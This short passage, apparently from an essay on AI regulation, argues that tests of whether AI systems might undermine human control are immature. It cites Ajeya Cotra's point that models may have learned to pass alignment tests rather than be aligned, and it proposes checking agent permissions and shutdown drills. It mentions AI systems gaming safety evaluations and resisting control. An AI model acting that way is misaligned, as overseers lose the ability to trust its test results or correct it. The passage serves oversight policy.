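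These judgments all rest on immature methods. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that training may simply have taught models to do well on companies' alignment tests. A sector regulator that asked developers for a loss-of-control test today would therefore struggle to interpret the results. It could get a clearer answer by checking an AI agent's permissions at a bank and watching staff switch the agent off.
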